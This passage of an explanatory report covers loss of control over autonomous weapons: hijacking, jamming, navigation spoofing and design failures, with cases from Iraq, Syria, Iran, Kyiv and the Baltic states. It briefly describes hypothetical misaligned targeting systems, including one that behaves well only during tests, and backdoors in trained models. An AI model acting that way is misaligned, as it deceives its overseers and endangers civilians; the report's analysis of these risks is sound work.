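# Hijacking and sabotage of autonomous weapons, compared with failures of their own design and goals

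## How an autonomous weapon is controlled and how control is lost

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons predate modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It attacks radars, and no person chooses which one. More recent designs add trained models, programs that have learned from examples to recognize targets in camera images or other sensor data.

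An autonomous weapon can harm the wrong people because an enemy has interfered with it or because its own design or training leads it to. From outside, the two can be hard to tell apart. Armed forces keep most failures secret, and in wartime each side has reasons to claim successes it did not have, so published incidents may be confirmed, claimed by one side, or disputed. Even reports that an autonomous weapon has been used can be one-sided or disputed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives two examples. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, which is a claim by one side. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters there on its own, but the drone's manufacturer disputes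 that.

Governments have not agreed on a definition either, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted in March. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. UN guidance is similar but adds identifying the target, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference brought together the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed one and the convention works by consensus. An expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

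American policy rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which as of this spring had last been revised in January 2023. The directive covers everything from design to use, and it includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in June that the president had ordered an updated version. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons needs redrawing. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack only the targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks, it is unclear whether a person or the drones have selected those targets.

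### Three degrees of human control

Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous weapon into two parts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The operator must be able to predict what the weapon will do where it is operating, and to correct it when it does something else. In this view, the operator loses control as soon as the weapon stops behaving as intended, whatever the reason.

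How quickly a person can correct the weapon depends on that person's role. In semi-autonomous operation ("human in the loop"), the machine stops and waits for a person to approve each attack. In supervised operation ("human on the loop"), it keeps attacking unless a person halts it. In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), nobody can watch and intervene in time, usually because there is no contact with the weapon. Under the definition above, only supervised and fully autonomous systems count as autonomous weapons.

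Supervision can be weaker than it sounds, because the supervisor needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and get an order through. Scharre compares the supervisor to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed, for whom the steering wheel offers only the illusion of control. Approval has limits too, since the person may learn of an error only after the first wrong attack, though they can then prevent a second.

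These degrees of autonomy depend as much on how a military uses a weapon as on what engineers have built into it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. A weapon's degree of autonomy can also change in flight. If a supervised drone loses contact with its operator and its software lets it keep attacking, it becomes fully autonomous, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

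### From order to strike

One of the hypothetical weapons in Scharre's report is a drone that carries several missiles and searches for enemy radars. Its mission begins on the ground, where a commander chooses an area, a period and a kind of target. Planners turn these choices into files, which they or the maintenance crew load onto the drone. The computers they use, together with the suppliers and update services behind those computers, form the supporting network. Everything the drone later does depends on this network, which never comes near the battlefield. Sabotage, which means damaging or altering a weapon, its software or its parts so that it fails or misbehaves, can happen in this network long before take-off.

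Once the drone is in the air, a command link by radio or satellite carries orders up to it and video and status reports down. An enemy may read this traffic, or jam it by drowning out the signal so that the weapon loses contact. Sending the drone false orders is much harder if it accepts only authenticated commands, which are cryptographically checked to confirm that they came from an authorised sender and that nobody altered them. The link may also carry a kill switch, a means of stopping or disabling the weapon after activation.

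When a drone loses its communications link, it follows a rule that its designers or commanders chose beforehand. Scharre distinguishes three such rules. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and does not use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets it finds.

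The drone needs an estimate of its position to reach its area and stay inside it. Satellite navigation supplies a position, and onboard motion sensors fill the gaps, though their errors grow with time. Jamming can block the satellite signals. Spoofing is worse in one respect, because false signals can make the weapon treat a wrong position as reliable, and the systems that use that position may show no sign of error.

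Next come the sensors that search for targets, here a receiver for radar signals and perhaps a camera. Their data go to the trained model, which assigns each object to a class such as "enemy radar", usually with a figure for confidence. Nobody wrote out the rules by which it does this, so nobody can simply read them. Scharre cites an experiment from 2015 in which networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did also labelled images resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. A trained model can also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that somebody has placed there and that appears only under a chosen condition. (Ordinary software can contain one as well.)

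Onboard software checks the model's answer against the mission's limits, steers the drone, releases a missile and reports the result, and then the search starts again. Such software normally contains errors. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at these lower rates it would have some 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

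A mistake at an early stage carries through to the later ones. If the weapon's estimate of its own position is wrong, a model that recognises radars perfectly can still send a missile at a radar on the wrong side of a border.

### Four causes, five outcomes

Suppose the drone destroys the radar of a civilian airport. An enemy may have altered the file that describes the drone's targets. This would be a compromise, which is deliberate interference by an adversary that changes what a weapon does, the information it uses or what it reports. Or a program may have loaded the wrong entry from a correct file. This would be a malfunction, which is the failure of a part or program to do what its designers built it to do.

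The other two causes lie in the drone's instructions or training, rather than in an enemy's actions or a broken part. The planners may have told the drone to attack every radar of a certain type inside a certain area, forgetting that the airport had one. This is a specification failure, in which a system does what its makers told it or rewarded it to do, but they wanted something else. Or the hostile radars in its training may always have been the most powerful ones, so the model learned to attack the most powerful radar. This is misalignment, in which a learned system pursues aims that differ from those its makers intended.

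Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give military examples of both. In one, a system meant to reduce enemy presence is scored on how little gunfire it detects, so it attacks building sites and fireworks. In another, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts tracking aid convoys. They also describe subtler kinds of misalignment, such as behaving well only during tests. All of these scenarios are invented. They clarify the terms but only weakly support the paper's conclusion that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. That conclusion would need evidence about how real systems behave.

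The four causes partly overlap. Scharre uses "behavioral hacking" for an enemy exploiting a weapon's predictable behavior without breaking into its systems. This counts as a compromise because it is deliberate, although the weakness lies in the design. Jamming can also combine with design. If an enemy jams a fail-deadly drone and it then attacks a bus, the enemy caused the loss of contact, but the drone's own side had chosen how it would respond.

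An attack on a weapon can have five outcomes, and each leaves its traces in a different place.

| Outcome | What the attacker achieves | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Reads the weapon's data or video without changing its behaviour | Copies of the material in the attacker's possession; the weapon's own records may look normal |
| Denial | Deprives the weapon of contact or position, typically by jamming | Measurements of the interfering signal, or failures in other receivers nearby at the same moment |
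| Redirection | Changes where the weapon goes without gaining command of it | A gap between the position the weapon recorded and its true path, as radar or another independent sensor tracked it |
| Disabling | Makes the weapon crash, shut down or fail to fire | The damaged part or altered program, set beside a sound copy |
| Takeover (hijacking) | Gains the ability to command the weapon, including to steer or fire it | Commands in the weapon's log that its operator never sent, or a demonstration of control before independent witnesses |

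Every outcome except interception can also happen without an attack and look much the same. Radios fail without jamming, navigation drifts without spoofing, and drones crash for many other reasons. A takeover is the hardest to prove from public material. An army that displays an enemy drone in good condition may have hijacked it, but it may also have jammed the drone, which then landed by itself, or found it in a soft field after it ran out of fuel. The log would usually be enough to establish what happened, but whoever holds it seldom publishes it.

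### Damage potential

The harm from a loss of control can be assessed separately from its cause. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is (what the weapon carries, what it attacks, who is nearby) and how long the failure goes uncorrected. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach.

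His comparison of four anti-radar weapons assumes that all four have the same seeker and targeting program and make the same mistake. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it can hit a wrong target only if one is in its narrow view during that time. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one. A drone that needs a person's approval before firing each missile can search just as widely, but its controller can stop the attack after the first error. A fully autonomous drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and repeat the mistake until it runs out of missiles.

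An army does not field just one of anything. Identical weapons share their software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and militaries should therefore, in Scharre's view, add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type in operation at the same time. When one fault or attack makes many weapons fail together, engineers speak of a common-cause failure. The following formula is only an illustration, which extends his idea to a fleet and describes no real weapon:

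harm = weapons affected × the smaller of (ammunition, wrong attacks per minute × minutes until stopped) × harm per attack

Ammunition and the rate of wrong attacks are measured per weapon. If 50 weapons fail together and each makes one wrong attack a minute, 30 minutes without contact allows time for 30 wrong attacks per weapon. Single-use munitions can attack only once each, so the total is 50. If each weapon carries 20 rounds, it uses all of them, and the total is 1,000. Multiplying either total by the harm per attack gives the number of deaths or destroyed buildings.

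If the operators regain contact after five minutes, the weapons with 20 rounds make 250 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. Regaining contact after five minutes rather than 30 makes no difference for the single-use munitions, because each has done its damage within the first minute. Only launching fewer of them or preventing the error helps. An enemy who takes over a single weapon with 20 rounds can make at most 20 attacks with it. This crude formula assumes a steady supply of wrong targets within reach and ignores fuel and the chance that somebody shoots the weapons down, so its results are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

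### Why autonomy may sharpen the cyber risk

Every modern weapon contains software that an enemy might attack. Vignard argues in a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, that autonomy makes this problem worse for three main reasons. First, a weapon that loiters for long periods without communication gives an adversary longer to find and use a weakness, while its operators cannot tell whether it still works properly and may have no way to repair it, recall it or shut it down. Second, the weapon's behaviour can be opaque. People use machine learning partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, and operators who are used to surprising behaviour are less likely to recognise it as a sign of an intrusion. Third, any weakness in shared code is present in every weapon that runs it. Using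 a variety of programs would limit the damage but would make it harder for weapons to work together. Vignard adds that after a successful attack a military might have to ground a whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an enemy.

The paper had no case of anyone breaking into an autonomous weapon, so its evidence for this argument came from ordinary software, conventional weapons and financial markets. One objection to the argument is that a weapon that needs no radio link gives an enemy no radio link to attack, and some people see the threat of jamming as a reason for more autonomy. Scharre thinks cutting the link to keep hackers out would be "a strange choice". It closes one way in but leaves others open, such as the equipment that technicians connect during maintenance, and it gives up any chance of stopping the weapon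 after launch. A break-in might become somewhat less likely, but it could do far more damage. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often enemies get in through the link and how often they get in some other way.

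## Attacks on the radio link between operator and weapon

An enemy can attack the radio link between a weapon and its operator from a distance. Anyone within range who has a suitable receiver can pick up the signal and, if it is unencrypted, read it. Jamming the link requires a transmitter strong enough to overpower the real signal at the weapon's or operator's receiver. To command the weapon, an attacker has to send messages in the exact format the weapon uses, and also needs a secret key if it accepts only authenticated commands.

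Reading the traffic is therefore the easiest of the three attacks and commanding the weapon the hardest, at least on an unprotected link. Encryption can make reading harder than blocking, because jamming a signal does not require decrypting it.

Most of the drones discussed below had a human pilot or flew to fixed coordinates, so they were not autonomous weapons. They are relevant because supervised autonomous weapons rely on the same kind of link, and one way to protect a piloted drone from jamming is to let it find its own targets.

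### Reading the link

Militants in Iraq watched live video from American Predator drones with software that cost $26, as Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft that the United States used for surveillance and missile strikes, and some Predators sent their video over an unprotected link. American troops found saved drone video on a captured militant's laptop in late 2008 and on other militants' laptops in July 2009, according to a passage from the same newspaper report quoted in Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009). US officials confirmed the interception but said they had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

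The military's reasons for leaving the video unencrypted are less certain. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, writing without inside knowledge in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), suspected the system's age, the cost and the difficulty of distributing keys. Video encryption equipment was uncommon in the mid-1990s, when the Predator was new, and would have added weight and expense. The United States also saw no enemy at the time that seemed able to intercept the video. Distributing keys would be difficult because the drone broadcasts to many ground units at once, and each would need a key to decode the picture. Under a simple scheme, an enemy who captures a single ground station can decode everything. A more complex scheme is harder for soldiers to use in the field, and a unit that mishandles its keys may lose the picture at a critical moment.

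By 2009 the military owned many ground stations built for the unencrypted signal, so it could not switch to encryption quickly. An unnamed defence official nevertheless told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Bellovin, writing a day later, thought it still existed.

Encryption protects the video only during transmission. The operators' computers hold the same information in readable form, and hackers from Fenix, a Ukrainian cyber centre, read it there from at least mid-2025 to February 2026. This account comes from InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group that supported the operation, and is reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026). The hackers broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and into the systems that drone operators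 used to monitor flights. They could see routes, missions and chats, and they passed what they saw to Ukraine's forces. InformNapalm says this helped those forces stop drones and strike command posts and launch sites.

This claim comes from one side, but some physical evidence supports it. The operators' software and chats contained data on drones whose serial numbers began with the same two letters, and drones from that series were found in Poland and on a beach in Latvia. The match makes it more likely that the hackers had the access they described. It is weaker evidence for InformNapalm's further conclusion that Russia sent drones into Poland in September 2025 to test whether Belarusian mobile phone masts could carry their signals. Russia said the drones had strayed.

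The hackers did not take control of any drones. Euromaidan Press writes that they could not, while Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* (2026) says only that they did not. If they were able to, they might have held back because one unexplained turn could have exposed an operation that was supplying intelligence around the clock.

### Blocking the link

*Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, describes "an intense cat-and-mouse game" over jamming for drone crews in Ukraine. It is harder to say how many drones jamming stops. In late September 2026, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was stopping about 70% of Russian drones in large attacks, and 57% of the newer jet-powered ones, according to *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). These totals do not separate drones stopped by jamming from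 those stopped by missiles, guns or interceptor drones.

The effect of losing the link is clearer in a case from early 2026, which involved no jamming. Russian forces had been attaching terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to cheap attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the effect on the Molniya, a drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of about 30 kilometres. A terminal let its pilots hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and Ukrainian jammers had little effect on the connection. On February 1, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine, and Ukraine then allowed only registered terminals to connect.

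Accounts from both sides indicate that the block happened, and Russian military bloggers wrote of a scramble for a replacement. The evidence for its effect is weaker and mostly Ukrainian. A brigade spokesperson reported fewer Russian assaults and drone flights, and an army spokesman reported fewer strikes by small piloted drones in the Zaporizhia sector. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, stopped giving detailed locations for the strikes it publicised, which the Institute for the Study of War takes as a sign that the block had hurt the unit. A lull of two or three weeks could have other causes. The army spokesman also said that the Russians had started dropping more glide bombs, so they had switched weapons for some of their attacks.

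### The takeover claim at Khmeimim

On the night of January 5, 2018, 13 armed drones flew towards two Russian bases in Syria, ten towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards the naval facility at Tartus. Three days later, the Russian defence ministry said that missiles had shot down seven. Electronic warfare units had taken control of the other six and forced them to land, and three of these had exploded on hitting the ground, according to the statement quoted by The New Arab. RFE/RL's *Russia Says 13 Drones Used In Attack On Its Air Base* (2018) reports that Russian forces gained control by overpowering the drones' radio signals.

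Later accounts differed. At a briefing on January 11, Major General Alexander Novikov said the six drones had landed "at assigned coordinates with the use of electronic warfare", according to the ministry's text reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Russia "Missiles & EW Defeated Drone Swarm Attack"* (2018). Russian operators may have ordered the drones there, or false navigation signals may have led them there. The latter would be redirection.

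In October a deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, said that the drones had switched to manual steering when they reached the Russian jamming, according to DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018). Fomin was accusing the United States of helping to coordinate the attack, so he had a reason to emphasise skilled pilots. If the attackers were still steering by hand at that point, the jamming had not yet cut their radio link. Fomin's account is compatible with Novikov's only if the Russians took over the drones afterwards, which Novikov's wording does not rule out.

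Other evidence does not settle whether Russian forces took control of the six drones. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, described them as disabled, a weaker claim than takeover. The ministry published images of downed drones, which DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* reproduced, but these cannot show who was commanding the drones when they came down. That three of the six exploded suggests crashes more than controlled landings, though a rough landing under Russian control might also have set off their explosives. The takeover is a claim by one side, and jamming or redirection would explain the evidence at least as well. DFRLab describes the drones as homemade, so even a genuine takeover would be weak evidence that the same could be done to military drones that check their commands cryptographically.

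### Cables and relays

The most direct way to escape jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries orders and video as light. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The shift gives some indication of how much trouble jamming causes, because the cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. The figure covers one Ukrainian force and may not hold for the others.

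Russia also uses fibre-optic drones, and Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (2026) reports that a Chinese company has been selling reels of up to 100 kilometres there. The sale of these reels does not prove that a drone can usefully carry one that far. Even if one can, drones that fly several hundred kilometres to a city need another means of control or guidance.

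One alternative is a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals on to the next until they reach the operator. If jamming or a crash removes one drone from the chain, the signal can take another route. According to a Ukrainian technology expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War, an operator can control a drone that has lost its own connection as long as others nearby can still relay the orders. The method needs many suitably equipped drones in the air at once. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), drawing on the work of a Kyiv analytical centre, reported that relays had extended the range of Russian control to 175 kilometres by September 2026.

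Cables, relays and satellite terminals all keep a person in control, but a drone with onboard target recognition can use a camera and a trained model to look for a target by itself. Jamming the command link then has no effect on its aim.

### Kyiv in autumn 2026

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range drone that crashes into its target and explodes. Russia builds its own versions, called Geran, which can fly to coordinates that planners enter before launch. The Institute for the Study of War assesses that in about June 2025 Russia began adding cameras and radio modems to some of them, so that an operator could watch the video and change the drone's course. In October 2025, a Ukrainian defence official confirmed that Ukraine had recovered and examined one of these modified drones.

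Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's president, has compared a radio-steered Shahed to a very large version of the small drones that pilots fly by camera at the front. He says such drones carried out the February 1, 2026 strike on a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, which killed at least 12 people. At the start of October 2026, Russian drones damaged one Kyiv bridge and repeatedly hit another, which then closed to road and metro traffic. Beskrestnov suggested that hidden relays inside the city might be carrying the operators' signals, but he said this hypothesis could prove wrong, The New Voice of Ukraine reported.

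Ukraine responded by jamming the drones' radio links across Kyiv. In *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026), Beskrestnov says the network has antennas and equipment at hundreds of sites, and that Ukraine's main jammer manufacturers worked around the clock to install it within weeks. By his account, which is one side's assessment of its own project, the network forced the Russians to pause, upgrade their Shaheds and look for other technical solutions.

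The jamming network can also disrupt Ukrainian equipment, because Ukrainian forces use many of the same radio signals for their own drones, for other weapons and for communication between units. Commanders therefore have to choose carefully when and how to use the jammers. This warning comes from a Wall Street Journal opinion article, summarised in *Україна створила «електронний купол» над Києвом для захисту від «Шахедів»* (2026), which adds that Russian engineers are already giving Shaheds antennas that resist jamming better.

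On December 2 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). The attack killed nine people and injured 47, by the mayor's count, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov attributed the scattered strikes to the city's two jamming systems, one of which blocks the drones' satellite navigation while the other cuts their radio control. Without either, he said, the drones now strike essentially "anywhere" under their own autonomous guidance. He added that jamming can neither bring a Shahed down nor steer it towards a particular area.

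The attack and the damage are confirmed, but this explanation comes from only one official. It has some credibility because he was admitting that a system built by his own government had a harmful side effect. However, he was also explaining why the defences had failed and arguing for more imported missiles.

News reports don't make clear what the drones did after losing both signals. The New Voice of Ukraine writes that they selected targets with onboard systems, which would make them autonomous weapons. Stanovych (2026) writes in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* that they strike wherever they happen to be. A drone that drifts off course and dives has not selected a target, so its strike would be closer to that of a stray shell than to an autonomous attack. Beskrestnov said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that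 Russia had used a different program that day.

UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* suggests another possibility, that jamming disrupts the drones that need a signal while those with autonomous guidance keep attacking. In that case, jamming did not make any drone autonomous in flight, and the damage came from drones that already had autonomous guidance.

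Some of the scatter may have been unrelated to guidance. *Куда попало* (Ханас, 2026) quotes the air force spokesman as saying that Ukraine stopped a considerable share of the drones over Kyiv and on the approaches to it, and that there were both direct hits and falling debris. Russia may also have meant to hit the city centre. Electronics from the wreckage could help distinguish these explanations, particularly if they recorded the drone's course and camera images in the last minute.

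### How far jamming leads to autonomy

A weapon without a radio link is, almost by definition, immune to jamming of that link, but its operator can't correct it either. Kyiv's experience appears to support the prediction that jamming will push militaries towards such autonomous weapons, though the evidence overall is mixed.

Ukraine's National Guard responded to heavy jamming by controlling drones through cables, and Russia tried satellite terminals and relays. All of these methods keep a human pilot. Militaries seem to value having a person who can see the target, and to look for ways to keep that person in contact before they do without one. Distance probably determines whether they keep the pilot. A cable works over a few tens of kilometres, but an attacker striking a defended city several hundred kilometres away has fewer ways to preserve the link, so onboard targeting becomes more attractive.

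The Institute for the Study of War assesses that Russia had begun fitting AI components to Shaheds by about June 2025. That was more than a year before Kyiv's network against radio control, so the network cannot have been the reason Russia started work on autonomous guidance, though it may have made Russia rely on it more. Earlier jamming may have been part of the reason, and so may a wish to hit moving targets or to manage with fewer trained pilots.

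In these cases, removing the link would have improved security mainly by protecting against jamming, since Fenix did not take control of anything and the takeover at Khmeimim is doubtful. Autonomy alone would not have kept Fenix out, because the hackers were in the operators' accounts and monitoring systems, and people still have to plan an autonomous drone's mission on a computer.

The effect of losing the operator's ability to correct an attack is harder to judge. An operator who can call off an attack protects civilians only if he wants to. If Beskrestnov is right about the bus near Ternivka, live control helped Russian operators hit it. Jamming may have prevented some accurate strikes on Kyiv's bridges and air defences while causing inaccurate strikes on whatever else lay below, and one day's casualties are not enough to determine whether it reduced or increased the harm to the city.

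## False navigation signals and weapons sent off course

A drone that flies to coordinates loaded before launch does not need a radio link to its operator, but it usually still depends on signals from navigation satellites. An enemy who imitates those signals can redirect the drone without breaking into its software. The public evidence for redirection is much stronger than the evidence for takeover.

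### How a receiver arrives at a false position

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast precise time signals from about 20,000 kilometres up. As WTOP, an American news station, explains, a receiver compares how long the signals of several satellites took to arrive and calculates its location from that. For each satellite, the calculation uses one equation:

speed of light × measured travel time = distance to the satellite + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

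The receiver must solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small changes in timing move the calculated position a long way.

A satellite navigation receiver's position calculation doesn't verify who sent the signals. Civilian signals have a published format, are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, and for most of their history carried no proof of origin. A spoofing transmitter overpowers them with imitations, from which an ordinary receiver calculates a wrong position. The US military encrypts a separate GPS signal for its own use, which makes imitation much harder but doesn't prevent jamming.

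The autopilot compares the calculated position with the planned route and steers to remove any difference. If the calculated position is 10 kilometres east of the true one, the autopilot keeps the weapon 10 kilometres west of its route, while the positions recorded in the log match the route exactly.

The motion sensors in many long-range drones give some protection against false satellite signals. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a Latvian news site's account of a BBC analysis, describes drones that navigate mainly by their own instruments and check their position by satellite only occasionally. If the satellite signal puts the drone in Tver while the instruments put it near Pskov, hundreds of kilometres away, the software ignores the satellites until a reliable signal returns. But the instruments' estimate of position also drifts, so the software has to allow for some difference between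 the two. Experts cited in Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* say that Russian spoofing shifts a drone's course gradually enough to avoid triggering a correction.

Jamming can also send a drone off course by leaving it only its motion sensors to navigate by, but nobody chooses the direction. From the ground, a jammed drone looks much like one misled by false signals.

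### Iran in 2011 and Texas in 2012

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, over Iran. Iranian television showed it a few days later, apparently almost intact, and President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false navigation signals, so it landed in Iran while its systems indicated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction and denied that Iran had brought it down.

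Iran's possession of the drone is therefore confirmed, but its account of how it got the drone is one side's claim. The good condition of the airframe fits a landing better than a fall from high altitude. But the display hid the underside, where a rough landing would have left damage, and a military drone would presumably have used the encrypted signal. Neither government published a flight log or a recording of the signals, either of which would have largely settled the question.

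The following June, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin tested the principle in the open, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. At the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the team sent false signals to a small civilian helicopter drone hovering several hundred metres away. The drone's navigation system calculated that it was climbing, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to keep it from hitting the ground.

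The test established that false signals alone can move a flying drone, without any tampering with its software. It only weakly supports Iran's story, because the researchers owned the target, knew where it was and worked at short range against unencrypted signals. And they only made the drone descend, which is much simpler than guiding it over a border to a particular runway.

### The Baltic incidents of 2026

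Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports near St Petersburg with long-range drones for much of 2026. Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40% of the country's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The drones fly north close to Latvia and Estonia, so a small error can put one over NATO territory.

The first crash of the series came on March 23, near a lake in southern Lithuania about 30 kilometres from Belarus. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister confirmed the next day that the drone was Ukrainian. Lithuanian radar had not detected it. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, think it probably veered off course during an attack on the port of Primorsk. On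 March 25, a second drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station without interrupting the electricity supply, and a third crashed in Latvia's Krāslava district. Both had flown in from Russia. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* reports that the wreckage there was identified as Ukrainian. Two more drones came down in south-eastern Finland on March 29, and Ukraine apologised.

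On May 7 three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. Two crashed and the third left, and firefighters found damage to four empty oil tanks at a depot in Rēzekne, 40 to 50 kilometres from the border, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Police concluded the next day that both drones had hit the depot, according to BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026), though some accounts place the second crash in a field. The commander of the Latvian armed forces said their sensors had not detected the first of the three drones, according to Inbox.lv.

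Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's government fell. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa complained that the armed forces had received anti-drone systems too slowly, and the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, left office on May 10. His party then withdrew from the coalition, which DW describes as already fragile. Siliņa resigned on May 14, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026), or on May 13, according to Meduza. Latvia had a new government on May 28.

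On May 15 Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people around Helsinki to stay indoors, though the armed forces later said no drone had entered the country's airspace. On May 17 a suspected Ukrainian drone crashed undetected in eastern Lithuania, and searchers found explosives near the debris.

Two days later a Romanian F-16 on NATO's Baltic patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia with a single missile, after the pilots had identified it by sight. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes the drone as probably Ukrainian and notes heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time. NATO told Reuters it was the first missile the patrol had fired in the alliance's defence since the patrol began in 2004. On May 20 a drone alert in Vilnius closed the airport and sent members of parliament underground. The government said it had not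 confirmed the drone's origin.

The incidents since then have followed a similar pattern, with a growing number of Russian drones among them:

- **June 8.** NATO jets shot down a drone over eastern Latvia. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Allied fighters shoot down foreign drone in Latvian airspace* (2026) attributes its arrival to Russian electronic warfare.
- **August 14.** Jets shot down another near Rugāji in Latvia. It was Ukrainian and had come from Belarus, "most likely" under the influence of Russian electronic warfare, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026).
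- **September 15.** An Italian jet shot down a drone over Lithuania that was probably Russian (more on this below).
- **October 18.** A Ukrainian drone carrying explosives blew up in northern Lithuania after entering from Poland, the Lithuanian prime minister said in nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu* (2026).
- **November 1 and 2.** Latvia's military judged that a drone which flew back to Russia was probably Russian and that one which crashed the next day was probably Ukrainian, though searchers had not yet found the second, according to EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026).
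- **November 11.** At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and one of the warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000, as Sytas and Golubkova report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes the attempt to stop one over Lithuania.
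- **November 27.** A drone briefly crossed into Latvia, and Estonia sounded an alert in six counties, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*. Latvia's military did not identify where the drone had come from.

### Deliberate steering or a side effect

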